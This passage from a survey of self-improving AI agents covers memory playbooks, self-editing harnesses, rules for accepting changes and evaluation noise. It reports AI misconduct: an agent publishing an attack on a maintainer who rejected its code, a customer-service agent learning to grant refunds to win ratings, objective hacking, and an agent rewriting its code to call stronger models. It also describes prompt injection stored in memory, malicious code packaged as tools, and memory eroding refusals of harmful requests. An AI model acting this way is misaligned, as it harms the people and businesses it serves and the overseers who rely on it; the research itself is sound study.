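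In another run, a transferred meta-agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader written by people. The best resulting agent raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, mostly by recognizing more of the partial and almost correct solutions. Output format cannot explain this gain. However, one successful agent does not show how much the transferred meta-agent contributed.

### What the meta-agents built

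The hyperagents' code shows what a better improver might consist of. One meta-agent wrote a performance tracker, a short program that saves every generation's score to a file. It subtracts the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five, and a positive result means the scores are rising.

Another addition was a persistent memory of conclusions and plans. In one entry, the meta-agent recorded that generation 55 had the highest accuracy at reviewing papers (63%) but rejected too many, while generation 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. When generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the meta-agent recorded that the previous edit had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

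The meta-agents also added checks for one-sided predictions and planned around the number of rounds left, trying ambitious changes early and small ones late. None of these tools is specific to papers or robots, which would explain why they helped with mathematics. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues base that explanation on reading the code and logs. They did not test it by removing the tracker or the memory to see whether imp@50 fell.

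### Letting the system choose the parents

In the main experiments, people wrote the rule that chooses parents. In a preliminary experiment, the system started with random choice and the latest hyperagent could rewrite the rule. In every run, the meta-agents soon arrived at a version of a standard method called the *upper confidence bound*. It adds a bonus to each agent's score,

c √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) ),

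where n is the number of children the agent has, N is the total number of children, and c sets the size of the bonus. Agents with few children get a larger bonus, so the search keeps returning to neglected ones. Later versions added further terms, such as a bonus for diversity and a rule to explore more when progress stalled.

The median score, averaged over papers and robots, was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. The meta-agents could write plausible selection rules, but these more complex rules did not measurably improve on the simple handwritten one.

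### AIDE² and the ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, studied the same question in agents that do machine-learning research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set task, such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite if the average score on hidden data goes up.

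Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four held-out benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the company's agent. Its rate of objective hacking on a separate set of programming tasks also fell from 55% to 32%, a difference of only nine cases out of 38.

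The new agent divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious to aggressive, and periodically tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also sends the model short summaries instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter. As with STOP, some of the new code does nothing. A rule meant to guard against lucky high scores never changed which solution the agent selected.

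The company's own agent ran the outer loop throughout, so all seven improvements came from a fixed improver. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an *ignition test*. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the company's agent in the same role. Both had to improve the same starting agent, in three runs of 50 steps each.

The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the company's agent. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the company's agent, but three runs are too few to establish that it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would cost too much. Still, it suggests that the discovered agent was not much worse in the new role. The comparison was demanding because the company's agent was a mature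 product, not the agent the search started from.

Yang and Xu's robot experiment was similarly inconclusive. A frozen model controls a simulated arm by following written rules and facts. A second model call revises these, guided by a text about how to learn from failures, which the system can also rewrite. At first the system filled this text with instructions for operating this particular arm, which might help with the tasks but would not make it a better learner. No rewrite passed the system's own test until the researchers banned robot-specific content. Rules produced with the new text scored higher on held-out tasks, but each version had only three runs, so the difference could be due to chance. With the new text, the arm also touched the table in two held-out episodes, which never happened with the original, so the new text failed a safety criterion set in advance.

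### Evidence on acceleration

For self-improvement to accelerate, each generation would have to produce larger gains than the last for the same effort, or equal gains for less effort. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish this, and that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. In the main AIDE² run, the accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps showed no sign of shrinking, but there was little reason to expect them to, because the improver was fixed.

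Improvements also tend to get harder to find. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 24 hours to improve a small agent by changing its scaffold, its weights or both. The first version a model tested typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain, and it was the largest single step in 25 of the 28 successful runs that the researchers analysed. The models improving the agent did not change, so this was not a test of self-improvement. But if returns usually fall this quickly, an improver would have to get much better each round to keep progress steady.

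In a September 2026 survey, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has shown reliable acceleration. The transfer of meta-agents to math grading supports the first conclusion, and the later experiments do not contradict the second.

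## Changing memory and tools while the agent is working

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors edit an agent between runs and score the result on a benchmark. An agent that changes while doing someone's work has less evidence about whether a change helped. It may never learn whether its last answer was right, and it often can't repeat a job to compare two versions of itself. The simplest change it can make is to add a note, which takes a single write to a file and can be undone by deleting the note. Ren and colleagues list speed and easy reversal as typical advantages of changing the scaffold instead of the model's weights.

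### Reflexion and Voyager

*Reflexion* (2023) describes one of the earliest methods. After an attempt at a task, a model uses the feedback, which may be only pass or fail, to write a short account of what went wrong. The program adds that account to the model's input for the next attempt. After 12 rounds on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, the method beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points. The agent gets several tries at the same task, so this result does not show that a lesson from one task helps with another.

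The agent in *Voyager* (2023) stores programs instead of written lessons. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. According to a later study, *VoyagerVision* (2025), one part of the agent chooses the next task, another writes JavaScript code to carry it out, and a critic checks the result. If the agent tries to make an iron sword with too little iron, the critic reports the shortage and the agent tries again. A program that succeeds goes into a *skill library*, where later programs can build on it. The agent could also use its library to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world, which is better evidence of lasting learning than success on a retry.

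### Agentic Context Engineering

As notes accumulate, the agent needs to organize them. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) describes a severe failure of this approach on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model replaced the memory with a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no memory.

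This loss of information has been called *context collapse*. Careful rewriting would still lose information, but more slowly. If each rewrite kept any given detail with probability 0.98, only about 30% of the details from the first task would survive 60 rewrites.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) avoids full rewrites by storing the memory as a list of separate entries, which its designers call a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a count of how often it helped or misled the agent, and one short piece of advice. An invented example might read: "Entry 47. Helpful 6, harmful 1. The contacts app returns results one page at a time, so keep requesting pages until one is empty." An update works as follows:

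1. The *generator* attempts a task with the playbook in its context, and notes which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The *reflector* reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, and writes down what can be learned from them. It may revise these lessons up to five times.
3. The *curator* turns the lessons into a few new or amended entries.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, appends the new entries and updates the existing ones in place.
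5. The program removes entries that are nearly the same in meaning as others, either after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context window.

All three roles can use the same model, as they did in the main experiments. The model is never asked to rewrite the whole list, so a bad update may add a misleading entry but cannot erase all the others at once.

#### Results with and without reliable feedback

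Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld and two financial tasks, FiNER and Formula. In FiNER, the agent must choose the right label from 139 options for items in financial documents. In Formula, it must do calculations. In the results below, the agent answered each test question and then updated its memory.

| Memory | AppWorld (average) | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
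| None | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, without correct answers | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, without correct answers | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers | not reported | 76.7 | 76.5 |

ACE's main reported score on AppWorld, 59.5, was achieved after a warm-up on training tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet apparently had no warm-up, so in a fair comparison ACE's lead is closer to 4 points than to 8.

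When ACE was not given the correct answers, it helped on AppWorld and Formula but made the agent worse on FiNER. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback available. An agent on AppWorld writes code and can see whether it runs. On FiNER, a wrong label in a financial document produces no error message, so the reflector has to guess whether the answer was right, and its guesses enter the playbook as advice. Most office work is more like FiNER than AppWorld in this respect.

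ACE's separate roles seem to matter less than its list of entries. A version that learned from training tasks before the test gained 17.0 points on AppWorld. It still gained 12.7 points without the separate reflector and with only one pass over the training tasks.

ACE is also much faster and cheaper than rewriting. On FiNER, updating the memory during the test took about an hour and a half and cost $2.90, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. A long playbook lengthens every model call, but providers reuse repeated text, which offsets much of the cost. With GPT-5.1, repeated text made up 91.8% of the input at the evaluation stage. An agent that keeps editing its playbook would probably save less.

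#### Correcting old entries

A list that mostly grows can fill up with outdated advice. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), from Meta, adds a backward step. After each task, the program revises the stored lessons that the agent consulted, based on what happened. The method beat memory systems and prompt optimizers on three benchmarks, partly by correcting lessons that were too general.

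New entries can also interfere with old ones. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) points out that an update that adds one ability may damage another the agent gained earlier. This problem has long been known in neural network training. The paper proposes checking that old abilities still work before adopting a change.

In ACE, the three roles follow fixed instructions written by people. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also makes the procedure for building the memory editable, much as Hyperagents did for the meta-agent. It reached higher accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, though on training tasks, not held-out ones.

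### How much memory helps

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, compared more than ten kinds of memory under the same conditions. They turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks. For each task, the agent searches its memory M_t for relevant entries, produces an answer, and learns whether the answer was correct. It then stores a record m_t of the experience:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t),

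where U is the rule for updating the memory. U may simply append the record, or it may summarize or replace what is already there.

They added two methods of their own. ExpRAG stores every task with its outcome and retrieves the ones most similar to the current task. ReMem lets the agent choose at each point whether to think, act, or refine its memory by removing unhelpful entries and reorganizing the rest.

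The table gives average success rates in four simulated environments that require many steps, such as finding and moving household objects.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Plain history | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ReAct (reasons before each action) | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Mem0 (a widely used memory product) | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 0.29 | 0.49 |
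| ExpRAG | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| ReMem | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Most of the specialized memory systems did no better than plain history. ExpRAG beat them all, though it is far simpler than several of them. ReMem's lead is partly due to extra reasoning, so ReAct is a fairer comparison than the baseline. With Claude, ReMem still beats ReAct by a large margin, 21 points.

Memory helped much less with single questions in science, mathematics and tool use. ReMem raised Claude's average score from 0.54 to 0.58, while one system that stores reusable workflows lowered it to 0.48. ReMem's gains tended to be larger when the tasks in a dataset were similar, probably because a lesson from one chemistry question rarely helps with the next.

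What an agent stores in memory matters as much as how it searches that memory. When Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts along with successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld with Gemini fell from 0.59 to 0.25. ReMem's rate fell less on the same tasks, from 0.66 to 0.57, and did not fall with Claude, presumably because ReMem could remove the bad examples.

These experiments used models from early 2025, and the agents always received feedback on whether they had succeeded. An agent with a current model would start from a higher baseline and have less to gain. An agent without that feedback would have more trouble telling good memories from bad, as ACE did on FiNER.

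### Writing tools in the middle of a task

Besides updating its memory, which changes the information it has, an agent can add new tools that make some tasks easier. Live-SWE-agent, for example, wrote a script that edits files and prints a warning if the text to be replaced is missing. The standard shell command, `sed`, changes nothing in that case but still reports success, so an agent could continue as if it had fixed the code. Another of Live-SWE-agent's scripts searches a project, skips irrelevant folders and shows only the first 20 matches, which saves space in the context.

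Some tools suit only one problem. While repairing software for a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script to display MARC files, which store catalogue records in a format that is partly unreadable as plain text. It could hardly have known at the start that it would need this script, and such cases are the main argument for making tools during the task.

In a test on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved 62% without making tools. It solved 64% when told at the start that it could make tools, and 76% when reminded after every step. The reminder only raised the number of tools per problem from 2.9 to 3.3. Xia and colleagues suggest that it leads the agent to make tools that fit the problem better.

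The gain was much smaller on the full set of 500 problems, where the same model went from 70.6% to 75.4%. Three other models gained between 3 and 4 points. The larger set gives the better estimate, because a 14-point gain on 50 problems means only seven more problems solved.

As with STOP, a weak model did worse when it could change its own scaffold. GPT-5-Nano solved 44% of the 50 problems with the plain agent but only 14% with the self-modifying one, because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task. Xia and colleagues propose saving the useful ones, which would give the agent something like Voyager's skill library.

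### Patching a running program

Gödel Agent, from Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, can change far more than its tools. It can rewrite the code that makes the changes, and the new code takes effect without a restart. If π is the agent's method for solving problems and I is its method for improving itself, one step is

π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g),

where r_t is the current score and g is the goal. As in STOP, the improvement method also revises itself.

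The agent has four basic actions: read its own code, test its current method, replace part of its code, and continue improving. To replace code, it uses *monkey patching*, which swaps a function for a new version in the memory of a running Python program. A loop that has already started would keep running its old code. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote the main procedure as a function that calls itself, so each new call uses the latest version.

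The agent improved itself on validation questions before a final test with GPT-3.5. On multilingual mathematics problems, it scored 64.2%. The step-by-step prompting it started from scored 28.0%, and the search method in ADAS, which has a fixed meta-agent, scored 53.4%. On three other benchmarks, the agent's lead over ADAS was at most 1.5 points.

With fewer restrictions, the agent reached 90.6% on the mathematics problems, mainly by rewriting its code to call stronger models, such as GPT-4o. Freezing the model therefore doesn't firmly limit what an agent can do if the agent can edit the code that chooses the model.

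Yin and colleagues also recorded how often self-modification went wrong in 100 attempts on the mathematics problems. The score dropped temporarily in 92 attempts, and in 14 the agent finished worse than it began. Four attempts ended unexpectedly, typically after the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself, which is the fate-sharing problem described for Exo. Crashes would have been more common without an error handler that catches a failed action and passes the error message to the next step. Removing it lowered the score from 64.2% to 49.4%.

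### Continual Harness and Prime Agent

Newer systems limit the damage by separating what the agent can edit from what keeps it running. Prime Agent, a coding agent from the company Prime Intellect, uses a design called Continual Harness, which *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) summarizes as alternating between acting and refining. *Prime Agent* (2026), the technical paper, lists four kinds of text and code that the agent can create, read, change and delete:

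- *prompt notes*, which are instructions about how to behave
- *memories*, which are facts
- *skills*, which are procedures the agent can run
- *sub-agent specifications*, which describe helpers it can call on again

The agent can request an edit, or a background call to the model can review recent events and propose one. The program applies each edit between turns, so nothing changes halfway through an action. It records what prompted the edit and what it was meant to achieve, and it keeps earlier versions so that the agent or a user can restore them. An entry lasts for one session unless someone explicitly asks to keep it for later ones. The agent can add to its base prompt but cannot rewrite it.

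Restoring an earlier version repairs the files but does not undo actions the agent has already taken. If a mistaken note leads the agent to delete a customer's records, removing the note will not bring the records back.

In *Prime Agent*, the announcement of the system, Karten, Zhang and Thomas report that it scored 95.5% with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. This is above the reported score for human experts. The result shows that an agent with an editable harness can perform extremely well, but it does not show how much the editing contributed. Prime Agent also gives the model a persistent Python session in which it can search its own history, and that may have helped as much.

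### Testing an edit without the right answer

Neither Prime Agent nor ACE requires a trial of an edit before adopting it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness²*, a project at Google Cloud, found a way to run such trials on new tasks that have no answer key. For each task, their system works as follows:

1. The agent does the task with its starting harness. This is the reference run.
2. A model that acts as editor reads the record and proposes two changed harnesses. One addresses general faults, such as poor planning, and the other adds knowledge specific to the field.
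3. The agent does the same task again with each changed harness.
4. The editor compares these runs with the reference and looks for changes in behaviour. It then combines the edits that seem to have helped, or keeps the original harness.
5. The agent does the task once more with the combined harness and hands in the result.

In one example, the agent had to prepare a memo from files on schedules, venues, labour and budgets. In the reference run, it never compared figures across files or reopened the finished documents. One edit made it list all its inputs, trace each figure to its source and check the finished documents with a script. The other added instructions for reconciling that kind of file. The final version scored 77.8, up from 43.1. The editor had no access to these scores, but the records showed whether the agent had checked its figures.

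After each task, the system saves the harness it used, with notes on what worked and why, in a library that the editor can consult later. The next task starts from the original harness, so an edit made for a legal memo does not automatically carry over to a spreadsheet task.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the editor, the system raised both tested models' scores on all three benchmarks of professional work. On WorkBuddy-Bench, which consists of office and programming tasks, GLM-5 rose from 64.2 to 75.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 77.5. Claude Opus 4.8 could have passed some of its own ability to these models through its edits. But five models, including Claude Opus 5, also improved on every benchmark when each edited for itself. Claude Opus 5 gained between 3.0 and 5.5 points.

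Without trial runs to examine or a library to consult, the editor made plausible-looking changes to the harness that lowered Gemini's score on programming tasks from 73.4 to 63.2. With a library from earlier tasks, the editor could improve on the original harness without new trials, but only if the system had explored many alternatives when it built the library.

This approach has two limits. A comparison shows that behaviour changed but doesn't show that the result is correct. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the editor may share the agent's biases. The second limit is that the system does every task at least four times, or 20 times in its larger setting. That is possible for a memo, but an agent can't send an email or make a payment four times to see which version works best.

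| System | What it can edit | When the edit takes effect | What decides whether it stays | What remains fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Library of programs | At the next task | A critic's judgement that the program worked | Model, roles |
| ACE | Playbook entries | At the next task | The curator's judgement; later removal of duplicates | Model, instructions for the three roles, merging code |
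| Gödel Agent | Its whole program | At the next call of the main function | The agent's own judgement, informed by test scores | Goal, scoring tasks |
| Prime Agent | Prompt notes, memories, skills, sub-agents | At the next turn | The agent's or user's choice | Model, base prompt, runtime |
| Harness² | Eight parts of the harness, including prompt, memory and scripts; the library | During the task; for the library, at the next task | Comparison of runs by the editor | Models, starting harness, the editor's instructions |

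### Agents that edit their own persona

Some agents in everyday use can also edit the text that describes their character. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, stores a description of its character and principles in a file called SOUL.md. The program loads it into the model's input at the start of each session. Under the instructions in the standard version, the agent may revise the file over time and should tell the user when it does.

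In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The operator later released the agent's SOUL.md file, which included an instruction not to stand down when the agent was right. It is unclear whether the operator or the agent wrote that instruction, and whether it caused the attack. A record of every edit, like the one Prime Agent keeps, would at least show who wrote it.

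A persona file has more influence than an ordinary note because it applies to every task. ACE's entry about the contacts app has no effect when the agent is writing an essay, but a line in a persona file about standing one's ground can affect any disagreement.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

An agent that keeps notes on what it reads can also store other people's instructions. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides a command in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may obey the command. The danger ends when the text leaves the context, unless the agent has saved the command to memory, in which case it can return weeks later.

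Suppose an assistant handles a company's email. A supplier writes that its invoices no longer need approval, and the assistant saves this as a fact: "Invoices from this supplier do not need approval." The summary leaves out the most important detail, which is who made the claim. In a new session a month later, the assistant retrieves the note and pays a false invoice. A filter that scans incoming messages for suspicious commands would probably miss the attack both times, since the supplier's message contains no command and the second session contains only the assistant's own note.

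A system like ACE might even strengthen such a note. The payment goes through quickly and without errors, so the generator could mark the entry as helpful.

Outside code can enter in the same way when an agent turns it into a tool. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects to make 371 test cases, then asked agents to package the projects as tools for later use. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time. When explicitly told to assess safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, so it could recognize much of the dangerous code but rarely checked for it unprompted.

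### Safety loss from accumulated memory

Memory can make an agent less safe even without an attack. Shao and colleagues tested this with a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent first worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies for solving problems. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, using requests from a separate benchmark, with and without these strategies in its context.

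| | Before | With accumulated strategies | With strategies and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced the harmful program | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. Shao and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on past experience instead of considering the new request on its own. The warning in the last column told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, but this recovered only part of the loss. Alternatively, any long text about programming may make the model more inclined to write code. A test with neutral text of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations.

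A second experiment tested agents that learn from ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. In one case, the patients in the agent's memory had responded well to reassurance and breathing exercises. When a new patient reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended deep breathing.

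On average, seven leading models chose an action that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and never did so without the memories. The warning reduced the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the memories to suggest a bad shortcut, these rates show how easily memory can mislead a model, but not how often it does so in practice.

To see whether an agent would learn such a shortcut on its own, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This is objective hacking through memory, since the agent learned to raise its rating at the expense of the business it worked for. This was a single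 simulation, but it suggests that a safety test before deployment, or even one every few weeks, could miss a change caused by a single conversation.

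## How changes are accepted, and what happens when the test is weak

The simulated customer-service agent began granting refunds too freely because it kept a lesson on the strength of one high rating. Systems that rewrite their own code usually demand more evidence. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* defines what that evidence should establish. Let A be the current agent, c a proposed change, and A ⊕ c the agent with the change in place. If J(A) is A's expected score over all the tasks its users will bring, then *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls the adoption of c reliable only if

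J(A ⊕ c) > J(A).

A system can only estimate J, by running the agent on a sample of tasks and scoring the results with a program. A larger sample makes the estimate less noisy, but it does not correct the error if the program rewards the wrong thing.

### Self-Harness

Programmers use *regression tests* to check that a change to a program has not broken something that used to work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built an acceptance rule on this idea. Their system starts with a frozen model and a minimal harness. One file holds everything the model may edit, including instructions, tools, sub-agents and limits on the length of a run. The same model solves the tasks and proposes the edits. Each round works as follows:

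1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and an evaluation system records the failures.
2. The evaluation system describes each failure by what the checking program rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. It groups failures only if all three descriptions match. Two attempts that ran out of time go into different groups if one agent was repeating a failed command and the other was waiting for a download.
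3. The model receives a summary of these groups, along with successful behaviour to preserve and a record of earlier edits. It proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure, and notes what each might break.
4. Each edited version attempts the original tasks and a second set that the model never sees.
5. The system accepts an edit that solves more tasks in at least one set and no fewer in the other. It merges the accepted edits into the next harness.

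If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of tasks solved in the two sets, the rule is

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

An edit that solves ten more tasks in one set but one fewer in the other is rejected, even though the total has gone up. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), by contrast, keeps even agents that score worse than their parents.

The surviving edits were modest. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model MiniMax M2.5 kept three. One added an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another corrected the label the agent used for images. The third interrupted the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to choose the smallest remaining step.

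Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tended to give up after errors. In one task it wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. One of its accepted edits adds a reminder after any tool error to create whatever file is missing. With the new harness, the agent rewrote the script and checked its output.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the second set of tasks, before and after.

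| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8 → 40.9 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | 45.6 → 55.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call the second set "held-out" because the model never sees it, but the acceptance rule uses it in every round, so it is a validation set. Any edit that lowered the score on this set was rejected, which partly explains why all nine combinations improved.

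Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The Terminal-Bench percentages imply 21 tasks with two attempts each, so the rise from 40.5% to 61.9% is from 17 successes to 26. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts. Its gain on AppWorld, however, from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 tasks, is much too large to be luck.

The rule also lets through many edits that do nothing. By chance alone, a useless edit scores at least as well as the old harness slightly more than half the time on each set. If the two sets are independent, it passes on both more than a quarter of the time. Repeating each attempt helps reject harmful edits but hardly changes how often useless ones pass, because the rule depends only on which total is larger.

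### When luck picks the winner

The more versions a search tests, the more luck inflates the best score. Suppose a search produces 80 equally good agents, each with a true success rate of 40%, and tests each on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score, meaning its typical random deviation, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or 6.3 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 80 will on average be about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate. The top-scoring agent will therefore appear to succeed on about 55% of tasks, 15 points above its true rate, even though it is no better than the others.

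Real scores are not independent, because the agents share most of their code and attempt the same tasks. Suppose every agent always solves 14 of the 60 tasks, never solves 26, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. Each agent's true success rate is still 40%, but the standard error falls to 3.7 points and the winner's score is only about 9 points too high.

Testing the winner on new tasks removes the exaggeration from its score. The DGM does this in part. It tests its most promising agents on 140 more SWE-bench tasks but keeps the first 60 in the final score. In the original example, the winner would score about 55% on the first 60 tasks and 40% on the rest, or 44.5% overall. That error of 4.5 percentage points could not explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%.

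In the DGM's Polyglot experiment, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%. The gain therefore shrinks from 24 points to 16.5 on the full benchmark.

The full 225 exercises include the 50. If the best agent solved the same number of those 50 both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. Choosing an agent partly because it scored well by chance would produce a lower score on the other 175, as would edits that happened to suit the 50. Ordinary sampling error could also explain much of the gap, because the standard error with 50 exercises is between 6 and 7 points. The improvement is still substantial, since 28.6% is twice the starting agent's score on the same 175.

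Results vary from run to run even with mature products. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. Where they could limit how much two harnesses differed, the difference was at most 2 to 5 points.

Detecting effects that small takes far more tests than most of these systems run. With success rates near 40%, measuring the difference between two versions with a standard error of 1.5 points would take about 2,100 independent attempts per version. At the DGM's price of about $350 for 60 tasks, that would cost more than $12,000 per version.

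### Gains that disappear on new tasks

A search can also fit its tasks too closely. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by dividing Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for a final test. It used Agentic Harness Engineering, in which a meta-agent reads records of failures and rewrites the harness.

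| Model | Starting harness, final test | Evolved harness, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

With 34 tasks and two runs per model, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. But its result is hard to reconcile with gains as large as those Self-Harness reported on the second set of Terminal-Bench tasks. The models here were stronger, so perhaps they had less to learn from a harness. Another possible reason for the difference is that the final test here was not used to choose the edits.

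Wang, Zhu and colleagues also object that harness evolution makes many attempts at the same tasks, so a fair comparison would give the original agent equally many. On the tasks they tested, trying again worked better than rewriting the harness. The original agent solved 82.0% on average when it made five independent attempts at each task and the tests picked out any success. Agents with a harness that evolved over five rounds solved 79.0% in at least one attempt.

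Unfamiliar games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, agents that could rewrite their harness while playing wrote tools for comparing successive frames and marking routes. With the same number of actions allowed, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The games gave frequent, detailed feedback, and the harness only had to suit the game in progress, so fitting it closely to that game does no harm. However, this does not produce a generally better agent.

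Many researchers still use the same tasks to search for changes and to compute the final score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) does this for one evolved harness, following the method's original design, and warns that this makes its comparison with other harnesses unequal.

### RRSI and its limits on edits

In machine learning, *regularization* means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data, so that it works better on new data. *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harnesses. It can edit any part of the harness, but it restricts how many edits it proposes at once and which ones it keeps.

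The number of separate edits in one proposal shrinks during the run. In round t of T, the limit is

b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

adjusted to a whole number. If the limit runs from 5 down to 1 over ten rounds, for example, it is 3 at the halfway point. Early proposals can combine several changes that work only together. Later ones contain few enough changes to show which of them helped. The system also records the result of every proposal, so that it does not keep testing ideas that have already failed.

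Before any test, a model acting as critic reads each proposal and rejects code that contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. Otherwise, such code could receive a high score, which might lead to similar edits.

An edit must then pass a test that allows for noise. RRSI runs the unchanged starting harness several times to estimate a noise band δ, the amount by which scores vary by chance. A new version must score at least S* − δ, where S* is the best score so far, so with S* = 80 and δ = 2 it needs at least 78. If RRSI compared each version only with the one before it, scores could slide from 80 to 79, 78 and then 77, because each drop would be within the noise band.

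Extra computation has to pay for itself. For a version whose score rises by ΔS, where ΔS is larger than δ, the fractional increase in tokens ΔC must satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where β₀ is the increase allowed for a negligible gain and β₁ sets how much more a larger gain can justify. RRSI also marks components for deletion if they produce no gain over several rounds. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes a similar rule in another system, SoL-Pi, which keeps only edits that improve the trade-off between tasks solved and tokens used.

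In the main comparison, the search used 120 legal tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as the frozen model. Xia, Han and colleagues then tested the result on new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Version | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
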